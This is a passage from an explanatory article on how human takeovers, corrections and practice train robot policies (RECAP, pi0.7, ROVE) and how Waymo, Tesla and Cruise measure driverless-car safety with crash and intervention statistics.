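Seven successes against three on the coffee task could easily be luck, but fifteen against none on the bottle task is much stronger evidence. The rates of human control alone would have been a poor guide to how well the policies performed. On the bottle task, those rates differ by about seven percentage points, while one policy completed half of its attempts and the other completed none.

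### A better policy or a more tolerant supervisor?

Takeovers may become rarer over several rounds of training because the policy has improved or because the supervisor has become used to it. Liu and colleagues interpret fewer and shorter takeovers as a sign that the operator trusts the robot more. That trust may be justified, but the crash in Tempe showed that people can also pay less attention to a machine that still needs supervision. Each task in the first Sirius experiments had only one operator, so the effects of the operator's habits could not be separated from the robot's performance.

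The later journal version of *Robot Learning on the Job* shows how strong those habits can be. Twelve university students, four of whom had operated a robot remotely before, each gave 50 demonstrations of the simulated nut task and then supervised 150 attempts.

| | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time under human control | 19% | 32% | 57% |
| Takeovers per attempt | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
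| Length of a takeover, in robot actions | 7 | 15 | 24 |

The study attributes the variation mainly to when people chose to step in and for how long. The most active supervisor controlled the robot for three times as large a share of the time as the least active one, a difference of 38 percentage points. ARMADA's intervention rate fell by less than that, 23.3 points, in two rounds of fine-tuning. The tasks were different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a change of operator between rounds could plausibly hide an improvement of that size or create the appearance of one.

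The choice of supervisor also affected how well the robot learned. Policies trained on one person's demonstrations and corrections succeeded in 44.8% to 72.7% of attempts, depending on the person. A policy trained on a mixture of data from all twelve people did worse than one trained on the same amount of data from the best group, and no worse than one trained on data from the weakest group. A company that hires more operators to collect corrections may therefore gain less than it expects unless it also checks the quality of their work.

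If a program decides when to request human help, the operator's mood no longer affects the intervention count, but the program's threshold can change. ARMADA recalculates its threshold in every round from recent successful attempts. If those attempts become more varied, the threshold can rise, and behaviour that triggered a request in the first round may not trigger one in the third. To compare rounds fairly, a developer could run the old and new policies with the same fixed threshold, or have the same people supervise both without knowing which is which.

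The most direct check is to let the policy work without help and count how often it succeeds, as Liu and colleagues did after each round. Failures were acceptable in their tests because a dropped gear does little harm and the table can be reset before the next attempt. For a car on a public road, a failed attempt may be a crash, so the developer has to rely on replays and on the judgement of the person at the wheel until the car drives with no one there.

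## Taking the safety driver out of the car (from 2020)

Waymo and Tesla both carry passengers in cars with no driver on board, but they reached that point differently. Waymo paid trained operators to supervise its cars for years and gradually took the operators out. In early 2020 it gave 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in Arizona, 5 to 10% of them driverless, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*. By that September its cars had driven more than 20 million miles in automated mode, including 74,000 without an operator. Tesla had customers supervise the cars they had bought, and opened a robotaxi service only in 2025.

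### How Waymo decides that a car is ready

Waymo makes a separate decision each time it wants to introduce new software, change the hardware, expand the operational design domain or remove the operator. It bases these decisions partly on what it calls simulated deployments, which estimate how the car would perform without an operator.

These take two forms. In one, a new version of the software drives through recordings of earlier trips. This is quick and needs no car, but the results depend heavily on the simulator. In the other, Waymo replays the takeovers from supervised driving on public roads, as Schwall and colleagues did for the Phoenix cars. Waymo considers this form highly credible because the software actually drove almost all of the way. Waymo uses both forms to estimate how often the car would crash, fail to finish a trip or break a traffic rule.

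A takeover therefore tells Waymo where to start a simulation, and the number of takeovers matters much less.

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo now uses. Six of them deal only with how the car behaves on the road:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Emergencies caused by other road users, scored against a benchmark such as a model of an alert human driver |
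| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that someone has to fetch |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |

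The other six cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, verifying requirements, handling software bugs, tracking unresolved risks, and monitoring cars in service. None of the twelve is an intervention rate. Takeovers count mainly towards predicted collision risk, which combines actual and simulated collisions.

Each method's owner writes a report on the new version. A committee of senior managers reads the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board of executives decides. The Board also approves the targets before the evaluation starts, so nobody can lower them after seeing the results. The committee and the Board use judgement to combine the twelve results, because Waymo has no way to add up risks from such different sources. No criterion outranks the others, although single events have blocked deployments.

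The Board can approve a software version with limits. It may exclude driving in dense fog, cap the miles the fleet can drive, allow fewer of those miles in a less familiar city, or release the software to a few cars first.

Favarò and colleagues don't give the targets, so outsiders can't tell whether a version passed easily or barely. A separate team tests the reasoning in Waymo's safety case, but its reviewers also work for Waymo. Waymo (2025) wrote in its summary of the criteria that the industry has no consensus on how to establish readiness. Another company could therefore run the same kind of review with much weaker targets.

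### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Once the cars are driverless, their crash record can test the predictions. The newest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles and eleven types of crash. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 92% fewer involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer involving cyclists and motorcyclists alike. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries.

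On its safety website, Waymo applies the same method to 220.6 million driverless miles, up to March 2026. The crash counts below are calculated from its published rates and percentages. The last column shows how much each result could vary by chance alone, assuming the human rate is exactly right.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
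| Serious injury or death | 3 | 50 | 94% | 83–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 66 | 371 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Any reported injury | 156 | 863 | 82% | 79–85% |

The range is widest for serious injuries because it is based on only three crashes. With so few, the long-run average over that distance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, still far below 50.

All three rows include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. They exclude crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even those it may have caused, because police data on human drivers also exclude vehicles that made no contact.

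#### Where the human rate comes from

To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and estimated miles for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, counting only the types of road its cars use and excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises the human injury-crash rate to compensate.

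That correction raises the human rate from about 2.66 to 3.91 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.71 is 82% lower than the corrected rate, and would still be 73% lower without the correction. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, where its comparison probably misses more human crashes than Waymo ones.

Location makes a larger difference. Human drivers have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates are 0.70 and 0.57. Waymo's reductions are therefore 90% and 72%, and they differ mostly because the human rates do. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers would lower the 90% reduction to 66%.

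#### Objections and replies

One objection is that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo replies that the comparison measures its effect on traffic as it is now. A separate study of insurance claims partly addresses the objection about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared with drivers of the newest cars, many of which had modern driver assistance.

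Professional drivers might be a fairer comparison for a taxi service, but Waymo says that no public source has enough data on them. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, made the comparison for San Francisco, using data from Uber and from a study of ride-hail drivers published by Cruise. Their estimates for the human and automated groups ranged from 14.1 to 63.9 crashes per million miles. Cruise's driverless cars had a higher crash rate than Waymo's, but Waymo had only about a million driverless miles and Cruise three-quarters of a million. Test cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers did, but this is little evidence of how those cars would have done alone.

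Waymo can't adjust the comparison for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Crashes are more frequent late at night, so the comparison understates the advantage of Waymo's cars if they do more of their driving at night than other cars do, and overstates it if they do less.

Critics quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance. To account for this, the comparison also leaves freeways out of the human rate. This makes the comparison fairer, but it can't show how safe the cars are on freeways.

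Waymo also did the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that the government publishes and lists which ones it counted, so other researchers can repeat the work. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) offers a partial check that doesn't depend on anyone's mileage figures. It compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that file reports, which can't show how often the cars crash overall. But if a car is especially good at avoiding one type of crash, that type should make up a smaller share of its total. Waymo's figures fit this pattern. Collisions between vehicles at intersections make up 13 of its 156 injury crashes (8%), compared with 340 of the 863 expected from human drivers (39%).

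The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 73 that caused injuries, about half as many as expected, and they make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. A car stopped at a light can do little about the driver behind it, but we can't tell from the counts how many of the 73 happened after a Waymo car braked when a human driver wouldn't have.

### Tesla's customers as supervisors

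Tesla sells its customers a Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and accelerates while the customer watches the road. Particle News reports that customers had driven more than 10 billion miles with it by 2026 and were adding about 29 million a day. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said that unsupervised driving would require 10 billion miles of data. When the fleet reached that total, he said Tesla would release unsupervised driving for customers' cars in the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest.

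Tesla's engineers have described in public talks since 2019 how this driving becomes training data. When the customer drives, the car can record a demonstration, made up of camera footage and the customer's steering, braking and acceleration. The customer's takeovers supply corrections when the system is driving. The cars can't send back everything, so onboard software selects short clips, and a takeover is one of the events that can trigger a recording. Tesla trains the next version on these clips and sends it to the cars, which then encounter new situations.

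This is the same loop as with the packing robot, but on a far larger scale and with untrained supervisors. If customers took over once every 500 miles, for example, the fleet would produce 58,000 takeovers a day. Many would teach the system little, because a customer may take over to get past a slow lorry or to choose a different parking space. Tesla therefore has to work out which takeovers corrected a mistake. It has not made public how much takeovers contribute to the system's training compared with ordinary driving.

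Tesla's supervised miles are much weaker as evidence that the car can drive alone. Tesla reports one major crash per 5.3 million miles with the system, against one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. Researchers dispute the comparison, according to Particle News, because the two figures are based on different ways of counting crashes and customers use the system more on highways, which are safer. A letter from Senator Markey's office says Tesla sometimes receives no data from a car after a crash, reportedly including several fatal ones, so its figures may leave out some of the worst cases. Even a perfect count would measure the system and an attentive customer together. The Verge makes the same point about comparing Tesla's billions of supervised miles with Waymo's driverless ones.

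### Robotaxis with and without monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor on board. The first crash happened in July, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).

Tesla began offering rides without monitors on 22 January 2026. Basenor's *Austin's Robotaxi Ramp-Up* reports about 30 cars running without them by early June, when Tesla extended these rides to its whole Austin service area. On 4 September, the day it added its two-seat Cybercab to the fleet, Tesla claimed one million unsupervised miles. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* found 420 autonomous Teslas in Texas's vehicle records, but a registered car may not be carrying passengers.

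Tesla also publishes a count of paid miles, which had reached 2.4 million by July (Juurikas, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles*). Tesla claimed only 380,000 unsupervised miles at that time, so most of the paid miles must have been driven with a monitor on board.

| Tesla's figure | Who was supervising | Closest figure from Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion miles in customers' cars | The customer | None |
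| 14 crashes in about 800,000 robotaxi miles | A safety monitor on most trips | 20 contacts in 6.1 million miles with trained operators |
| 2.4 million paid miles | A monitor on most trips | None |
| 1 million unsupervised miles | Nobody on board | 220.6 million driverless miles |

The second row allows a rough comparison. Tesla had one crash per 57,000 miles, while Waymo's supervised cars in the Phoenix area had one contact per 305,000 miles in 2019, so Tesla's cars crashed about five times as often. Some of that difference may come from the roads, since Waymo's figure covers only Phoenix-area roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles an hour. Tesla's 14 crashes are also too few for a precise rate.

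The figures in the last row are comparable, but Tesla's covers a short distance. Waymo's website lists the human rate for Austin as 3.35 injury crashes per million miles. A first million unsupervised miles without an injury crash would be just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that Tesla's cars do better than human drivers there. It would take about 4.2 million miles without an injury crash to show that they do as well as Waymo's. Both calculations assume that Austin's roads are typical of those in all the cities where Tesla drives.

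#### What Tesla reported to the regulator

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes of automated cars. The reports include very minor contacts. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour.

Until May 2026, Tesla was the only operator of automated cars that withheld the descriptions of all its crashes, according to Electrek (2026). Tesla argued that publishing them would harm it financially. When it released the descriptions, they largely supported its account. In most of the crashes, an inattentive human driver had run into the back or side of the Tesla, much as happens to Waymo's cars.

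The newest filing covers mid-June to mid-July 2026 and lists two crashes of unsupervised Teslas in Texas. According to EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026), another vehicle hit a stationary Tesla in both cases. One was waiting at a red light when an SUV behind it tried to change lanes. Neither Tesla had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

The descriptions also revealed crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, a safety monitor in Austin asked for help, and a remote operator took control, accelerated to 8 miles an hour and drove over a kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator drove a car into a barricade at a construction site at 9 miles an hour. Both cars had a monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, 2026). A third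 car hit a pole or tree in Houston at 2 miles an hour. ArenaEV's *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report* counts these three among 22 crash reports and suggests a pattern in which the software fails to handle a situation and the person who takes over crashes the car.

The two Austin crashes happened within the 10-mile-an-hour limit that Tesla described to Senator Markey, so the limit reduced their force but didn't prevent them. They also show that an intervention can cause a crash. But three slow crashes don't show that remote driving is dangerous in general, since Tesla hasn't said how often it drives cars remotely.

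Two days after Electrek reported the Houston crash, Elluswamy claimed that any reports involved other vehicles hitting stationary Teslas, according to Smart Cities Dive. The claim is consistent with that crash only if the car had a monitor on board or if Tesla doesn't count remote driving as unsupervised. A driverless service could improve its record by having people remotely drive its cars through the hardest places and leaving those stretches out of the count.

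### Cruise's requests for help

In 2023, the New York Times reported that Cruise's remote staff assisted its driverless cars every 2.5 to 5 miles and that the company employed 1.5 operations workers per car, as quoted by Nexa (2023), a research centre in Turin. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied on the forum Hacker News that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time on average, in complex city traffic. Cruise then told CNBC that a remote assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles, according to Gizmodo.

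The two figures are compatible. A car that averages 12 miles an hour takes about 22 minutes to drive 4.5 miles, and 2 to 4% of that is 27 to 54 seconds.

Cruise said that the frequency overstated how much the cars depended on people. Its spokesperson Tiffany Testo explained that a car often started a session before it was clear that it needed help. In Teslarati's account, Vogt also objected that the Times had counted the sessions that cars started. The staff gave the cars what The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* calls "wayfinding intel" but didn't steer them, and there was one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. If each car needs help 2 to 4% of the time, and no two ever need it at once, one person could in theory look after 25 to 50 cars. Cruise's staffing therefore left some spare capacity for simultaneous requests. The 1.5 workers per car must have included many people with other jobs.

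In 2020, Cruise reported to California that its cars had one disengagement per 28,520 miles. Three years later, its driverless cars started remote sessions more than 6,000 times as often as that. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the first included only disengagements that met California's definition, while the second included every time a car contacted the control room, even if it turned out not to need anything.

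Vogt also wrote that reducing the rate further would save little money because 2 to 4% was already so low, and that having people review certain situations was useful. A company with this view has no reason to push the rate towards zero. The rate may stay level while the driving improves, or fall because the company decides to spend less on assistants.

#### The October crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

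California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The DMV called the cars unsafe for public operation and said Cruise had not initially shown it footage of the second movement. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video. The company soon stopped driverless operation everywhere. In November, Cruise (2023) announced further steps by its board on "safety and transparency", and the head of law and policy at its owner, General Motors, became Cruise's chief administrative officer.

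Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, and the car did so without recognising that this collision was different. A remote assistant could hardly have prevented this, because the car moved off within seconds without waiting for advice. A fleet with one session every 4.5 miles has about 220,000 sessions per million miles, so one more after a crash like this would not visibly change the rate. No rate could have shown whether the company would be open with the regulator afterwards, which was a factor in the DMV's suspension.

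#### What Waymo and Tesla disclose

Waymo has published more about what its remote staff may do than about how often they do it. According to its 2020 readiness paper, a remote assistant can confirm what the car has detected, add information about the situation, or tell the car to pull over and stop. Waymo states that the car never needs remote help with anything that is safety-critical or too urgent to wait for the network, but the school bus incident shows that a remote assistant's advice can still affect safety.

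By 2026 Waymo had about 43 vehicles for each agent on duty, more than twice as many as Cruise had in 2023. Waymo's cars may request help less often, its agents may finish each request faster, or the cars may wait longer for a reply. The staffing figure doesn't show which of these explains the difference without a request rate and waiting times. Tesla hasn't published a request rate either.

### The evidence after the driver leaves

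In 2019, Waymo's cars in the Phoenix area had operators on board and at least one disengagement every 226 miles, and the company could replay each one in its simulator. Injury crashes in its driverless cars are much rarer, at about one every 1.4 million miles. Waymo can still collect near-collisions from driverless trips and simulate how they might have ended. But the software has to detect them without an operator to flag them, and the recordings no longer include a human driver's response that the next version could learn from.

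Requests for help fill only part of the gap, because the car makes them when it is unsure. They leave out its confident mistakes, as they did with Chernova and Veloso's simulated car. In a driverless fleet, such a mistake may come to light only through a crash, a passenger's complaint or a reported traffic violation.

Stoppages matter more once nobody on board can move the car. Waymo sets targets both for stops from which the car can recover and for strandings, after which someone has to retrieve it. A company could reduce crashes by making its cars stop in any uncertain situation, but stopped cars can block buses and ambulances. The crash rate and the stoppage rate therefore have to be read together.

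The crash record has a clear advantage over takeovers because it doesn't depend on an operator noticing a danger or on a simulator's estimate of how it would have ended. But people may get hurt before the company learns of a fault. Waymo therefore still starts with operators on board when it expands to a new place, and records their takeovers before removing the operators.

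## General-purpose robot models: demonstration, correction, practice (from 2023)

In most of the robot experiments on takeovers, each policy learned a single task, such as hanging a mug or folding a towel. Since 2023, developers have tried to build one large model that can control many kinds of robot and do many tasks from written instructions. Google DeepMind's RT-2, published that year, introduced the term "vision-language-action models" for these systems. Robots that use them still learn from demonstrations, often from corrections and sometimes from practice, but they start with what the model has learned from other robots and the web.

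### From web pictures to arm movements

Training starts with a vision-language model, a network that has learned from web data to answer questions about images. It can recognise a bottle and a box, but it can't move an arm. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) explains how Physical Intelligence adds this ability. The company took Google's Gemma 3, which has about 4 billion adjustable settings, and attached a smaller network, with 860 million, that generates the movements. The combined model receives current and recent images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints, and a written prompt. It outputs the next 50 movements at once, which is one second of motion on most of the company's robots. The robot performs the first 15 or 25 before it switches to a newer prediction.

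The training goal is behaviour cloning with a prompt added:

maximise the average of log π(a | o, C),

where a is the next 50 movements in the recording, o is what the robot has recently sensed, and C is the prompt.

People often do the same thing in different ways. If half the operators move a bottle around the left side of a box and half around the right, a network that predicts the average movement will run the bottle into the box. Many developers avoid this with flow matching, which turns random numbers into a movement in several small steps, so that the result can be a left turn or a right turn but is rarely something in between. During training, the program mixes a recorded movement A with random noise E,

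mixture = τA + (1 − τ)E,

and the network learns to predict A − E, the direction from the noise to the movement. Suppose A is 0.6, E is −0.2 and τ is 0.25. The mixture is then 0 and the correct direction is 0.8. Following that direction for the remaining 75% of the way gives 0.6, the recorded movement. π0.7 takes five such steps to produce each set of 50 movements.

### Collecting demonstrations

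Because teleoperation ties up both a robot and an operator, developers also record people who work without a robot.

| Method | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The robot's own camera images and joint movements | Nothing the policy needs, but the operator is often slow and clumsy |
| Hand-held gripper with a camera | The path of the gripper and the view from it | Whether a robot's arm could follow the same path |
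| Camera worn by a worker | The worker's hands and what they do to objects | Robot movements, and how hard the worker presses |

Public collections of robot data are small compared with what companies hold. DROID, which 13 institutions published in 2024, contains about 76,000 demonstrations, or 350 hours, and took 50 people a year to collect. Physical Intelligence trained π*0.6 on tens of thousands of hours. Generalist, another robotics company, claimed in November 2025 to have 270,000 hours.

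Developers seldom publish what these recordings cost, but the hours allow a rough estimate. If an operator costs $30 an hour, 20,000 hours of recordings cost $600,000 in operators' time. The full cost is higher because operators also spend time resetting the table and making unusable recordings, and the company has to buy and repair the robots. Physical Intelligence evidently employs many operators. For one experiment, Ai and colleagues recruited ten who were all among the most experienced 2%, which implies a pool of at least 500.

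### What annotators add

A recording shows what the operator did but not how well, so for π0.7, people divide the recordings into steps and describe each one in words, such as "pick up the peeler". They also score the quality of the whole attempt from 1 to 5 and mark the stretches that contain a mistake, such as a missed grasp. The program measures speed by the length of the recording, rounded to the nearest 500 time steps, or 10 seconds on a robot that moves 50 times a second.

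All of this goes into the prompt during training. A clumsy attempt can then help teach the model without being presented as a good one, because the prompt labels it as quality 2. When the robot works, its prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only the fastest 15% of recordings reached.

Ai and colleagues tested these labels on laundry folding. They ranked the human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% and on the full set, with and without the labels. Adding the worse demonstrations could harm the model when they were unlabeled, but with labels the model kept improving as the data grew, even though average quality fell. At least for this task, labeling therefore lets developers use demonstrations they would otherwise have to discard.

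### RECAP, step by step

In Physical Intelligence's view, demonstrations easily get a robot to succeed half of the time but rarely every time. Its answer is RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies", where RL stands for reinforcement learning. The company used it to train π*0.6 as follows:

1. Train the model on the whole collection of demonstrations, together with a second network, the value function, that predicts how far a robot is from finishing its task.
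2. Train the model further on demonstrations of the one task it is to master.
3. Let the robot attempt the task. It makes some attempts alone, and in others an expert watches and may take over. A person records whether each attempt succeeded.
4. Update the value function with all the recordings of the task.
5. Use the value function to label each of the robot's actions as better or worse. Label every human correction as better.
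6. Train the policy on all the recordings, good and bad, with the label in the prompt.
7. Run the policy with a prompt that always asks for better actions, and repeat from line 3 if necessary.

The method needs only a simple reward. The robot loses 1 point at every time step and many more if it fails, but nothing extra if it succeeds. The value V of a situation is the total reward the robot can expect from there to the end. If it is sure to succeed and needs 2,000 more steps, V is −2,000.

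An action's advantage measures how much it changed the robot's prospects. When it trains on a particular task, Physical Intelligence looks 50 steps ahead, or one second:

A = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(after 50 steps) − V(now).

Suppose the packing robot expects to need 2,000 more steps to close a box.

| What happens in the next second | Steps it then expects to need | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
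| It works at the expected pace | 1,950 | −50 − 1,950 + 2,000 = 0 |
| It folds a flap unusually quickly | 1,900 | −50 − 1,900 + 2,000 = +50 |
| It crumples the flap | 2,300 | −50 − 2,300 + 2,000 = −350 |

This lets the program find a mistake made long before the failure it causes. A robot that makes espresso may grasp the portafilter, the handled basket for the ground coffee, at a bad angle and get stuck only when fitting it into the machine. If the value function has learned that such grasps end badly, V falls at the grasp, and the grasp gets the bad label.

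The label I is "positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise. Physical Intelligence generally sets the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts counts as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, it allows only about 10%, because the policy trained on demonstrations was already reliable but slow. Training then looks for the policy that will

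minimise the average of −log π(a | o) − α log π(a | o, I),

where α sets how much the labelled version counts. In practice, the program leaves the label out of 30% of the examples, so one network learns both to act as the recordings do on average and to act as their better parts do.

The difference between the two can also exaggerate the improvement. The final policy chooses action a with a probability proportional to

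π(a | o) × [π(a | o, positive) ÷ π(a | o)]^β.

Suppose the robot grips boxes from above in 80% of the recordings and from the side in 20%, but the side grip makes up 60% of the positive actions. With β = 1, the robot uses the side grip 60% of the time. With β = 2, the top grip gets a weight of 0.8 × (0.4 ÷ 0.8)² = 0.2 and the side grip gets 0.2 × (0.6 ÷ 0.2)² = 1.8, so the robot uses the side grip 90% of the time. Physical Intelligence mostly keeps β at 1 because high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

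The weakest part of the scheme is the rule that every correction counts as positive. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated that as few as half of the corrections in their simulated tasks improved on what the robot would have done. Physical Intelligence concedes that operators can't guarantee the best behaviour and that a takeover can be disruptive. The company relies on corrections to fix large mistakes and on the robot's own attempts for the rest.

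### What π*0.6 achieved

Physical Intelligence tested the method on a robot with two arms and three cameras. People judged each attempt against a list of criteria, and the robot also had to finish in time:

| Task | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Fold and stack a T-shirt or a pair of shorts | 200 seconds |
| Fold and stack varied laundry (trained on 11 kinds of item, tested on a button-up shirt) | 500 seconds |
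| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds |
| Fold, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 seconds |

The main measure was throughput, the number of successes per hour, because a robot can be reliable but too slow to be of much use. A robot that makes 20 attempts an hour and succeeds in 90% of them has a throughput of 18, while one that makes 10 and succeeds in 95% has 9.5.

The most informative comparison is with the same model after the first two steps, when it had learned only from demonstrations. Further training on the robot's own attempts and the corrections more than doubled throughput on varied laundry and espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. In most of the remaining failures with boxes, the robot ran out of time.

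The company tested its own product, and its claims are not all consistent. The web announcement said that experience on the robot more than doubled the success rate for espresso as well. But if the final rate was just over 90% and the failures had halved, the earlier rate was already about 80%. The announcement also showed the robot making espresso from 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night, while the paper mentions a continuous run of 13 hours. A long run shows that the robot can keep going, but gives little indication of how many of its drinks were good.

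Physical Intelligence also compared RECAP with two established ways of learning from the same recordings. One, advantage-weighted regression, copies good actions more strongly and largely ignores bad ones. Robots trained this way succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly. The other, a version of proximal policy optimisation, was stable only when each update changed the policy very little, and with such small updates it performed poorly.

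#### How much came from corrections, and how much from practice?

Four of the tests bear on this.

| Task | What the robot learned from after the first demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, all without corrections | 50% higher throughput; success above 90% after one round |
| One T-shirt, collar facing up | Two rounds of 600 attempts, all without corrections | 97% success from a starting position that often defeated the earlier policy |
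| T-shirts and shorts | Corrections, without the robot's own attempts | Worse than with both |
| Boxes | Two rounds, each with 600 attempts alone and 360 with an expert who could take over | Throughput fell after the first round, then doubled; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

Practice alone was therefore enough to make the robot faster at folding and to remove a specific fault. It is unknown how much corrections added on the harder tasks, box assembly and espresso, because no test removed them while keeping the practice. Physical Intelligence reports that the balance between corrections and practice depends on the task, and that using both generally works best.

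In the second round with T-shirts and shorts, the robot mostly became faster, while its success rate hardly changed. Counting interventions per shirt would not have shown this improvement, because nobody has to intervene when a robot is only slow.

Practice still takes a lot of human work, since people have to judge the attempts, put the laundry back and sometimes take over. Each round of training also used about 200 hours (range 20 to 520) on an H100, an Nvidia AI processor.

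### π0.7: one model that inherits the practice

π*0.6 was really a set of specialists, each trained separately for its task. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence reported that π0.7, a single model with no extra training for any one task, matched the specialists at laundry, espresso and boxes. On varied laundry and boxes, it completed more tasks per hour than they did.

π0.7 still relied on practice by the π*0.6 specialists. Its training data included their practice attempts, labelled for speed, quality and mistakes. When Ai and colleagues left out all the recordings of robots working by themselves, the model did worse on every one of these tasks, above all in throughput. It also did worse when they kept those recordings but removed the labels.

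The new model, π0.7, adds the ability to use skills in new settings. Physical Intelligence had collected its folding demonstrations mostly on light arms and had none from a pair of larger, heavier industrial arms. π0.7 still folded shirts successfully with the heavy arms in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators, also folding shirts with those arms for the first time, succeeded in 80.6%, though they would presumably have improved with practice.

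A person can also teach π0.7 a new task by talking it through the steps. The company had no recordings of a robot loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, but the robot carried out the task as a coach gave instructions such as "open the air fryer". A second model then learned from these sessions to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well as with a live coach. A log that counts only takeovers would leave out spoken coaching, so a coached robot would appear to be working alone.

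Success rates were often above 90% on tasks in the training data but only 60 to 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. These may not have been entirely new. Ai and colleagues note that their dataset is so large it may contain related skills they don't know about, and similar appliances did appear in the human videos and in data from other laboratories.

### ROVE: takeovers of uneven quality

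Taking over a humanoid is much harder than taking over a pair of arms on a table. *ROVE* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company XPENG Robotics and three universities, describes the process. A supervisor pauses the robot when they expect a problem. An operator with a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment then copies the robot's pose as closely as possible, and the supervisor hands control to the operator. Even skilled operators tend to hesitate at first or pull the hand back. They get little or no sense of touch from the robot, and their joints don't move exactly as its joints do.

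The method therefore divides a takeover into adaptation, when the operator is getting used to the robot's position, and recovery, when the task moves forward again. It puts the penalty for the failure at the end of the adaptation stage, so the value function counts the operator's hesitation as part of the failure rather than the recovery.

The second change concerns the value function itself. RECAP's predicts the average outcome from each situation. If half the recordings from a certain position took 100 more steps and half took 300, it predicts −200. ROVE's gives extra weight to the better outcomes: when it fits the data, an outcome above its prediction counts with weight τ and one below it with weight 1 − τ. With τ = 0.9, the prediction V that balances the two sides satisfies

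0.9 × (−100 − V) = 0.1 × (V + 300),

which gives V = −120. The hesitant takeovers then barely affect the estimate of what a good recovery can achieve. The value function also learns from videos of people doing the task, which contain mistakes and recoveries that the robot has rarely shown.

ROVE tested a humanoid with dexterous hands on two tasks. Over three rounds of attempts and takeovers, the robot's successes rose from 9 to 16 out of 20 at erasing marks from a whiteboard, and from 17 to 26 out of 30 at putting bread into a toaster. Gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

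HG-DAgger, which copies every correction, did worse on both tasks than a policy trained on demonstrations alone, and the robot often hesitated as the operators had. In these tests, corrections did harm unless the good parts were separated from the bad. ROVE also did better on average than XPENG's version of RECAP, a rival method, although ROVE's developers made that comparison themselves.

The evidence for where to place the penalty is weaker. *ROVE* reports that success on the whiteboard task fell from 80% to 50% when the penalty moved to the start of the takeover, but that version also used a longer horizon to calculate advantages. With the longer horizon alone, success was 65%, so moving the penalty accounts only for the drop from 65% to 50%. That is a difference of 3 attempts in 20, which could easily be chance.

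### TIDE: retraining during the shift

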